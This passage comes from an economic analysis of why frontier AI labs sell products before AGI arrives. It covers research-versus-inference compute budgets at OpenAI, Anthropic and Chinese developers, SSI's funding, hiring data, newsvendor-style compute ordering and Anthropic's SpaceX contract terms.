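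However, the research benefit is a strong argument for building coding models but a weaker one for selling them, because a lab could keep a model for its own researchers. To justify selling it, the lab needs benefits from customers, such as revenue or reports of failures on programs unlike its own, that outweigh the loss of the chips those customers use.

A product also insures the lab against AGI arriving late. Suppose the lab's research programme will bring in $120 million when AGI arrives and nothing before. The programme is worth $100 million today in the fast case and $40 million in the slow case. The product, if it has no value after AGI arrives, is worth $50 million in the fast case and $200 million in the slow case. Each therefore does well when the other does badly. Investors can spread their money across companies, so they do not need each lab to insure itself. The insurance mainly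 helps them if it keeps a lab from running out of money and breaking up a research team that would be hard to reassemble.

An interviewer for the venture-capital firm a16z asked Altman which of OpenAI's bets would help it reach AGI and which were hedges against uncertainty. Altman said that Sora, the video generator, was relevant to AGI even though it did not look that way, because *world models*, which learn how physical surroundings behave and change, would be more important to AGI than people think. He defended Sora as a contribution to research, although hedging would also have been a respectable reason to build it.

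### Simpler explanations

A product may earn back its cost before AGI arrives. If the product in the illustration earned $60 million a year instead of $30 million, it would be worth its cost even in the fast case, and even if it left the lab nothing useful afterward. A lab can therefore ignore AGI when it considers a product that pays for itself in less than about 20 months. Many features added to an existing model probably pay for themselves that quickly, since the lab has already paid to train the model.

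Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* instead treats Anthropic's newer products as like call options, which are rights to buy something later at a set price. Its clearest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But by early 2026 the tool was bringing in revenue of roughly $2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate a few months before, and ordinary profit could justify spending on a product growing that fast. The article's argument is also about demand for the products and would apply equally well if AGI were impossible.

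A second explanation is that investors want to see revenue. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described OpenAI's tests of advertising in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT as a move to impress potential investors. This explanation can be hard to tell apart from the argument that revenue pays for research, since in both the lab builds products because it needs funds. The difference is that the lab uses its customers to persuade investors to pay, rather than spending its customers' money on research directly.

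Competition for users could also explain the rush. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman predicts that most people will want a single AI service that is useful across their whole life and works with their other apps. If he is right, the first company to win a user may keep that user for years, so developers have to hurry whatever they believe about AGI. A large user base might also be valuable when AGI arrives, because the company could offer AGI to all its users at once. But it is probably worth much less to a lab that reaches AGI late, because users would have a strong reason to switch to a rival's much better AGI, which could help them move their files and settings.

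The last explanation is that the labs do not expect AGI soon. The computer scientist Cal Newport made this argument in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* in October 2025, soon after OpenAI launched Sora as a social video app. Altman had compared testing GPT-5 to testing the first atomic bomb, and Amodei had warned that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. Newport argues that if a company still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy, it would not try to make quick money from advertisements beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling.

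Newport's inference holds under the assumptions in the first version of the illustration. If the product leaves nothing behind, a lab that builds it now must believe the fast case has less than a 22 percent chance. If the lab could not wait, the limit would be 67 percent. But the inference fails if the product leaves behind $60 million or more, or pays for itself quickly, because the lab would then make the same choice whatever it believed about the date.

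Advertising is weak evidence of long timelines because it can quickly raise money from a company's existing users. Sora supports Newport's argument better. A video app needs its own staff and large amounts of compute, and Newport points out that established competitors such as TikTok are far cheaper to run. Fortune reported in May 2024 that Sora was not ready for a market launch, partly because of its cost. World models would have to be quite important to AGI to justify such an app, and a lab can study them without running a social network.

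OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, about six months after the app's launch. It also gave up handling purchases in ChatGPT, limiting its shopping features to helping people browse products. Axios reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff that OpenAI was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. A company might make these changes because it had come to expect AGI sooner, or because it wanted to stop losing money on video. OpenAI also kept testing advertisements, so it would be hard to infer a change in its AGI timeline from its products.

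### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to skip products. On its website, SSI describes superintelligence as its "entire product roadmap" and says it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

Investors were willing to fund SSI without revenue. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. Fortune (2025) reported the following February that it was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, still with no revenue. In Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that Gross had left and that he himself was now chief executive. He also turned away companies rumoured to want to buy SSI, writing that it had the compute and team it needed.

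Sutskever argues that products take compute and staff time away from research. He told Patel that SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but that much of the rivals' compute goes to inference. They also need engineers and salespeople, and their researchers have to work on product features. He said the gap in research resources is therefore a lot smaller than the gap in funding. Patel replied that companies like OpenAI were spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the rivals divide their research compute among many lines of work, and that a lab does not need the largest possible scale to prove a new idea.

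The illustration can include this argument by counting displaced research as part of the product's cost. Suppose the lab spends $100 million on the product and loses another $50 million of research value because its best people are busy with customers. Even if the product leaves behind $100 million when AGI arrives, building now gains $33 million and waiting gains $36 million. So a fairly modest loss of research can make waiting the better choice. The loss is probably larger for a small lab with a few exceptional researchers than for a company that can hire a separate sales force.

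When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe". He saw merit in staying out of the market's "rat race", but gave two reasons why SSI might change course. AGI timelines might turn out to be long, and it is valuable for the world to see powerful AI in use. The first is the insurance argument, and the second is close to the case for learning from deployment. Sutskever added that he would release even a superintelligence gradually, and that it might learn many of its skills on the job.

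SSI still had no product in late 2026, but it had much more money. In July, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply chips to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product". It didn't disclose the size of the investment, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) and other outlets put it at $5 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), written in late November, reports that SSI had raised about $8 billion and had roughly 50 employees, but had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave SSI a 3 percent chance of releasing or announcing anything by the end of the year and a 40 percent chance of showing nothing publicly through 2028.

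In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. This is weak evidence because the newspaper named no source. The same article quoted one investor, Gavin Baker, as expecting SSI's first model within about a week, but no model appeared. In a November forecast, FutureSearch (2026) argued that the money SSI has raised protects it from short-term commercial pressure.

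SSI shows that investors will put billions of dollars into a lab with no revenue, at least if they trust its founder, but not that they would fund research on OpenAI's scale this way. Nvidia, which sells chips, is also an unusual investor. Globes wrote that SSI would probably return the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, so the $5 billion may not have come on terms that other investors would offer. Nvidia did, however, see some of SSI's unpublished research before investing. SSI has published no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether avoiding products has helped it.

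### Three predictions

If labs build products largely to support later research, three things should follow. Product and research budgets should grow together, because product revenue funds research, which improves products. Developers that expect AGI soon should prefer products that help with research, such as coding tools, over products that only earn money. Developers with other income should depend less on AI products to fund their research. The table shows whether the simpler explanations lead to the same predictions.

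| Explanation | Budgets grow together | Short timelines favour products that feed research | Other income reduces dependence on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products are profitable | Yes | Only if those products also earn the most | No |
| Investors want revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labs expect AGI late | Yes, if research improves products | No | No |
| Labs compete for users | Yes | No | No |

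The first prediction is a poor test because every explanation is compatible with it. Both budgets would also grow if compute became more useful for everything. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reports Altman's view that more compute will bring both AI breakthroughs and higher revenue. A better test is whether research spending changes when a lab's product income changes for a reason unrelated to its research, such as a lawsuit over advertising. If revenue pays for research, an unexpected loss of income should soon reduce research spending. It should hardly change if investors judge the research on its own merits and are willing to replace the lost money.

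The second prediction separates the explanations better, but testing it requires evidence of what each developer believed before it chose its products. If an observer infers short timelines from a focus on coding, the prediction can't fail. OpenAI's changes in March 2026 fit the prediction, but they also fit the view that coding and business customers pay more. How a developer treats less profitable tools would be more informative. For example, a lab that expects AGI soon might keep a money-losing tool that speeds up experiments but close a video app that loses the same amount.

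The third prediction applies most clearly to Google DeepMind, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising on its search engine and other services. A bad year for AI subscriptions should affect Google DeepMind's research less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The explanation based on investors leads to the same prediction, since Google DeepMind does not have to raise its own money. Competition for users gives Google a strong reason to build AI products even though it does not need their revenue, because people who ask a chatbot may stop using its search engine. A large product effort at Google would therefore be consistent with the third prediction, as long as its research spending did not rise and fall with AI revenue.

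## Do the labs' budgets and hiring fit the case for products?

AI developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute between serving customers and research. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and the financial statements companies publish before going public. The definition of research varies among these sources, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

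Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took almost three quarters of the total. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to get what OpenAI spent in 2024. The research share would be 77 percent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years, and 69 percent if it did not spread the cost at all.

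OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's reported spending on cloud computing at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so research and inference each got about $8 billion in 2025. Research compute grew by about 60 percent from 2024 to 2025 while inference more than quadrupled, and only about a third of the additional money went to research.

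These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Until 2026, OpenAI booked 20 percent of the revenue from those products and did not pay for the compute. In Epoch AI's high estimate, this compute equalled about 25 percent of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that much as inference would lower the research share in 2025 from half to 40 percent.

OpenAI filed to go public on June 8, 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). Separately, the journalist Ed Zitron reported its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft. That share, about $17 billion, is in line with a cloud bill of $16.3 billion, although OpenAI also rents chips from other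 companies.

### Experiments and final training runs

Developers spend little of their research compute on training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

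Most of the $500 million comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Values near the middle of these wide ranges give roughly $400 million. Even if GPT-4.5 cost twice that, final training runs would have taken less than a fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

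Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two smaller Chinese developers and got 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on the cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

So these developers spend most of their research compute finding out what works before they commit to a large run. This resembles the staged projects that Roberts and Weitzman studied, in which a firm funds each stage partly to gain information. But the resemblance is weak evidence for real-options reasoning, because almost any company that does research tries ideas on a small scale first. The theory also implies that a firm should spend less on experiments if it can learn the results from rivals. MiniMax, which trails the leading labs, fits this, but Z.ai also trails them and its ratio is close to OpenAI's.

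### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI also broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table adds OpenAI, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74 percent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | About 8,000 | About 8,000 | About 50 percent |
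| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60 percent |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 79 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 95 percent |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are the most reliable, since both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from The Information's reporting on the company's projections in December 2025. Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40 percent, which means serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Epoch AI treated all of that cost as compute.

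Much firmer figures for Anthropic became public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares. It contains audited accounts for 2025 and unaudited accounts for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion.

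*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) adds third-quarter results from an amended filing of November 2. In the next table, the compute costs for the first and third quarters are derived from the reported growth rates. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

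| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

Anthropic intends to keep improving the ratio in the last column, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The compute cost includes research, so the company could raise the ratio immediately by doing less research. A higher ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that it serves customers more efficiently.

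Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the filing to put paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending at most at 38 percent in 2025 and at most at 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to free users and the company's own use of its models, as well as to research and model development.

Anthropic spends less than 73 percent of its compute on research, because that figure also includes free users and internal office work such as drafting sales emails. Free users are a cost of the product, since some of them later pay and the rest still use chips. Anthropic does not publish the share for either group, but if, to use invented figures, free users took 10 percent of compute and staff outside research took 5 percent, research would take 58 percent. Gan quotes the company as treating its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses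 "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may not have precise figures itself.

The fall from 38 to 27 percent does not show that Anthropic lost interest in its products. If the 27 percent applies to the $8.9 billion expense, paying customers used at most $2.4 billion of compute and brought in $16.3 billion, or at least $6.70 per dollar of compute. Some of that revenue went to sales staff and the cloud companies that resell Claude. Even so, ordinary profit is enough to explain why Anthropic sells access to models it has already trained.

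Anthropic says in the filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it deliberately sells less inference than customers would buy, and therefore values additional research compute above the revenue it gives up. This would be good evidence that Anthropic is paying for future opportunities, but the $6.70 is an average. To sell more, Anthropic would have to serve customers who are willing to pay less, perhaps much less. Anthropic may also run short of capacity because it keeps prices low to win customers from rivals.

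### Chips at five developers

Epoch AI estimates chip use for OpenAI, Anthropic and three developers that belong to larger companies. The estimates combine research, training and inference. Epoch AI measures chip use in Nvidia H100s and converts other chips to H100s based on how many 8-bit operations they can perform.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
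| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed that its chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure and the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or rented cheaper ones, or OpenAI's memo may have been wrong.

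Sutskever's point that inference narrows a rival's lead in research also applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had about 46 percent more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If each company split its chips as it split its spending that year, OpenAI had only about 22 percent more for research. The ranges in the table are wide enough that Anthropic could even have had more.

For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's compute the lab gets. Epoch AI tries to leave out core business such as choosing which ads to show, but it is not sure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's other products. It also does not publish a split between research and inference for either lab.

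### Hiring

Developers do publish their job openings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the roles open in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings, including roughly 200 in sales and 50 in research.

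Many of the new roles are for engineers who help customers use AI. These roles grew from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of the products.

This hiring fits any AGI timeline, because someone who signs up a large customer can earn back their year's salary within months. It also spares researchers from dealing with customers.

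The percentages cover only jobs that the companies wanted to fill, not existing staff, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. Research needs fewer people and more chips than sales does, so a company could fill most of its vacancies with salespeople and still use most of its compute for research, as Anthropic may have done in 2026.

### Do product and research budgets grow together?

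If product revenue pays for research, product and research budgets should grow together, and they did. At OpenAI, both grew between 2024 and 2025, though spending on inference grew much faster. Anthropic spent at least $6.5 billion on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, assuming again that Gan's percentages apply to the whole expense. It spent roughly $4.2 billion on those purposes in all of 2025, and its revenue was growing even faster than this spending. This growth supports the prediction but is also consistent with the simpler explanations.

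By 2026, revenue was paying for research at Anthropic, which had not been true a year earlier. In 2025 the company had expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors covered more than half of its expenses. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, which means customers covered about 96 percent of its operating costs, including research. At OpenAI, customers covered 38 percent in 2025.

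Anthropic might have been able to do the same research without that revenue. Tully reports that the company raised $65 billion in late May 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would have paid for years of research at the rate it was spending in early 2026. But investors may have put in the money only because revenue was growing so fast, in which case Anthropic still needed the product. The accounts fit both the view that labs need revenue to pay for research and the view that they need it to persuade investors.

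A better test would be a loss of income for reasons unrelated to research, which the third quarter of 2026 did not provide. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, while growth in its compute costs rose from 64 to 77 percent. The company might have been expected to cut back if research depended on revenue, but its revenue was still growing and it had arranged most of its compute 12 to 18 months earlier. The slowdown was also related to research, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which attributes it partly to Anthropic's models having become less useful relative to competitors' models.

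Anthropic did make one new decision that quarter, which was to spend $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic may have used the extra chips to serve customers, so that rising demand didn't take compute away from research, or to run experiments and speed up research. Outsiders can't tell which, because, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out, the filing omits both the volume of text that Anthropic's models processed for customers and the amount of its contracted compute that was in use.

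### Do short timelines favour products that help research?

Developers that expect AGI soon should favour coding tools and other products that speed up research, but their beliefs are hard to observe. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan for "closing the loop", in which AI takes over improving AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That suggests fairly short timelines, but a company worried about competition would write the same thing.

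Anthropic's products fit the prediction. Denain and Hutcheson found that it was hiring mainly to improve its core products, with five openings for Claude Code and none for designing its own chips. But much of the money is also in coding, and a company that expected AGI in 2045 would also have wanted the customers Anthropic has gained. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the filing.

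OpenAI's hiring is harder to explain. In March 2026 it had 15 openings for a portable device with a camera and only 10 for improving Codex, its coding tool. It also had seven in robotics, three for health features and two for new social products. A new device takes a long time to design and manufacture, and it would do little to speed up AI research. The robotics openings are easier to reconcile with short timelines, since AGI would need machines to act on the physical world. The device could be worthwhile if it left OpenAI with many loyal users when AGI arrived, but entering the hardware business for that reason would be risky.

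The device therefore counts somewhat against the prediction if OpenAI does expect AGI soon, and it is the only evidence that does. It may instead show that OpenAI gives substantial weight to a late arrival and wants a business that will last. Its executives' statements don't settle which is true, because a company raising money has reasons to make AGI sound close. The job counts are also small, and many engineers work on systems that serve several products. The counts date from early March, before OpenAI announced later that month that it was ending Sora as part of its turn toward coding and business users. The evidence also can't distinguish the prediction from the explanation that labs build whatever pays best.

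### Do developers with other income depend less on AI products?

Google DeepMind had about as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2025 without needing to raise money from outside investors. This fits the prediction that a developer with other income depends less on AI products to pay for its research, but it barely tests that prediction, because Google might have given its lab fewer chips if its AI products had sold badly. A better test would compare DeepMind's research compute with Google's AI revenue over several years, but neither Epoch AI's estimates nor Google's job openings allow that comparison. DeepMind's openings reveal little even about sales, because Google's existing sales organisation sells its Gemini models. The evidence so far neither supports nor contradicts the prediction, and even with better data, researchers would still have to distinguish it from the explanation based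 on investors.

The prediction leaves out investor funding, which MiniMax and Z.ai relied on. Neither belongs to a larger company with a profitable business, so both should have depended heavily on their products. Yet Z.ai's revenue covered about 9 percent of its expenses in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax's covered about 17 percent over nine months. Investors paid for nearly all of their research, as they have for SSI's. A developer without other income can therefore operate with little product revenue while investors are willing to wait, at least at this scale. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in six months, an amount OpenAI spends in little more than a week.

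SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, now rents out part of its chip capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. This brings in income without the need to attract users to its own AI products, but SpaceXAI can't use those chips for its own research, and some of them may speed up a rival's. A developer convinced that AGI was close and that it could get there first would probably keep its chips. But SpaceXAI was the smallest of the five developers, so SpaceX may have had more chips than SpaceXAI's researchers could use well. Because the comparison covers only two independent developers and three inside larger companies, one decision like this can change how the two groups compare.

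## How do labs commit to computing capacity before they know the demand?

The short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 was expensive. Cheaper capacity takes a year or two to arrange, because somebody has to find a site, connect the power and install the chips. A lab therefore has to order most of its compute long before it knows how much customers will want.

### Amodei's timing problem

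At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, in December 2025, Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue a year later would be $20 billion or $50 billion. In a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained how this uncertainty affects compute orders. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could in principle have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to start in late 2027. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion with fivefold annual growth, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

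Amodei was much more certain about the technology than about the revenue. Fortune quotes him as expecting a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within one to two years. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, but that the delay could be as long as five years. A lab could therefore be right about when AGI arrives and still go bankrupt if revenue came later than it had planned.

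Patel objected that a lab with such short timelines should want far more compute. If customers were slow to adopt the new system, the lab could use it for AI research. He thought Anthropic's orders looked compatible with the view that AI was ten years from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied that research compute has diminishing returns, so raising research from 50 to 70 percent of a lab's compute would make its models only slightly larger. He added that a rival that bought much more might go bankrupt before it benefited.

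### How much to order

The standard solution to this problem is the *newsvendor rule*, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a lab thinks that demand next year is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 billion to $50 billion. Enough capacity to support $1 of revenue costs 60 cents, so the lab earns 40 cents if customers use it and loses 60 cents if it sits idle. Anthropic's reported gross margin in 2025 was also 40 percent.

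Let *p* be the probability that demand does not exceed the order. One more dollar of capacity then earns 40 cents with probability 1 − *p* and loses 60 cents with probability *p*. The lab should keep adding capacity until the two balance, which happens when

*p* = lost margin / (lost margin + cost of idle capacity) = 40/(40 + 60) = 0.4.

There is a 40 percent chance that demand is no more than $32 billion, so the lab should order $32 billion of capacity, which earns it $10.4 billion on average. If it ordered $35 billion, the average demand, it would earn only about $150 million less. If it ordered enough for the highest possible demand, it would earn $5 billion.

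The risk of bankruptcy reduces how much capacity a lab should order. Suppose the lab also has to pay $8 billion for research and staff and has no savings. If it orders $32 billion of capacity, there is a 24 percent chance that demand will be below $27.2 billion and the lab will be unable to pay its bills. If bankruptcy would destroy another $10 billion of value, for instance by breaking up the research team, the lab should order only $26 billion, which lowers the chance of bankruptcy to 12 percent.

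Competition gives the lab a reason to order more capacity, because customers it turns away may go to a rival and stay there. If each dollar of unmet demand also costs the lab 50 cents in future profit, it should order $38 billion of capacity. When the bankruptcy cost is included as well, it should order $34 billion.

More uncertainty about demand should lead a lab to order less capacity if idle capacity costs it more than lost sales, and more capacity if lost sales cost it more. If demand could be anywhere from $10 billion to $60 billion, the lab in the basic example should order $30 billion of capacity instead of $32 billion. But if it earned 67 cents on each dollar of capacity it used and lost 33 cents on each dollar left idle, it should order $40 billion with the original range and about $43 billion with the wider one.

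The rule also explains how Amodei could expect AGI soon and still order cautiously. Suppose revenue will be either $1 trillion or, if growth comes a year late, $100 billion. With a margin of 40 cents on each dollar of revenue, a lab should order for $1 trillion only if it gives that outcome a probability above 60 percent, even ignoring the risk of bankruptcy. So a lab could think fast growth is more likely than not and still order for the slow case.

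Patel's point about research weakens the case for caution. If a dollar of spare capacity is worth 30 cents to the lab's researchers, the cost of idle capacity falls to 30 cents and the threshold drops from 60 percent to 43 percent. In the earlier example, the best order rises from $32 billion to about $37 billion. However, experiments run on spare capacity don't bring in cash to pay the cloud bill, so they do little to protect the lab from bankruptcy.

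### Flexibility in compute contracts

A lab can reduce its risk by keeping some choices open. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), describes two common ways to buy cloud computing. A customer can pay by the hour for what it uses, or negotiate a larger contract that usually commits it to a minimum spend.

Suppose the lab in the example can rent extra compute after it sees demand, at 80 cents per dollar of capacity instead of the 60 it pays in advance. Running short then costs it only the 20-cent difference, so it should order $27.5 billion in advance and rent the rest as needed. Its average profit rises from $10.4 billion to about $11.8 billion, so short leases can be worth having even at a price a third higher. If losing a customer to a rival also reduces future profit, a lab might sensibly rent compute that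 costs more than the customer pays.

Being able to switch chips between customers and training also gives a lab some protection if it misjudges demand. Amodei gave the example of a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers, who would pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers use only $30 billion of the compute, revenue is $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion of compute for research. If they use $70 billion, the lab makes a profit of $110 billion and has $30 billion of compute for research. Amodei concluded that demand, not the lab, determines the split. Actual spending shares are therefore a poor guide to what a lab intended. For example, OpenAI's research share may have fallen in 2025 only because customers wanted more than it had expected.

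Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software makes it easier to switch between suppliers, lowers Anthropic's costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

Building in stages is the clearest real option in Anthropic's filing. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, the company leases chips in data centres dedicated to its use. It secures the data-centre space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. Anthropic is therefore committing first to the part that takes longest while delaying the largest expense, much as the theory recommends for a project with a long construction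 lag.

The sites are still large commitments. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic had signed a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic can order fewer chips, but it may have to keep paying for the space.

### The right to cancel the SpaceX agreement

Anthropic began renting chips from SpaceX in May 2026, and the terms changed several times over the next few months. Under the terms in SpaceX's first prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX soon added an initial period in which neither could give notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the later versions.

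| Document | Monthly payment at full delivery | When either company may first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | No initial period stated |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic's filing, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

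The October agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic can avoid most of that cost by paying for the 90 days, about $9.3 billion if all the chips are running. An ordinary contract of this size, with no exit, would be far riskier.

But SpaceX can also leave the deal, and it would probably want to when compute was scarce and Anthropic needed it most. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him explaining that SpaceX might need the compute back. Both companies therefore have an option to leave, and SpaceX's may be more valuable.

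SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors report in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that either company can give notice after the end of the year. Google is in no danger of bankruptcy and got a similar clause, so Anthropic's clause is weak evidence that Anthropic was seeking protection against low demand.

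### What Anthropic paid for short-term compute

By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). This was well above the $20 billion to $50 billion that Amodei had mentioned in December. In his February account, a lab that underestimates demand makes a large profit because serving customers leaves it fewer chips for research. Anthropic instead made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. In Amodei's example, a lab cannot get more chips at short notice and must serve extra customers with those it already has, whereas Anthropic could pay to rent more.

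The loss is a poor measure of that price. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the donation charges involved no cash. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

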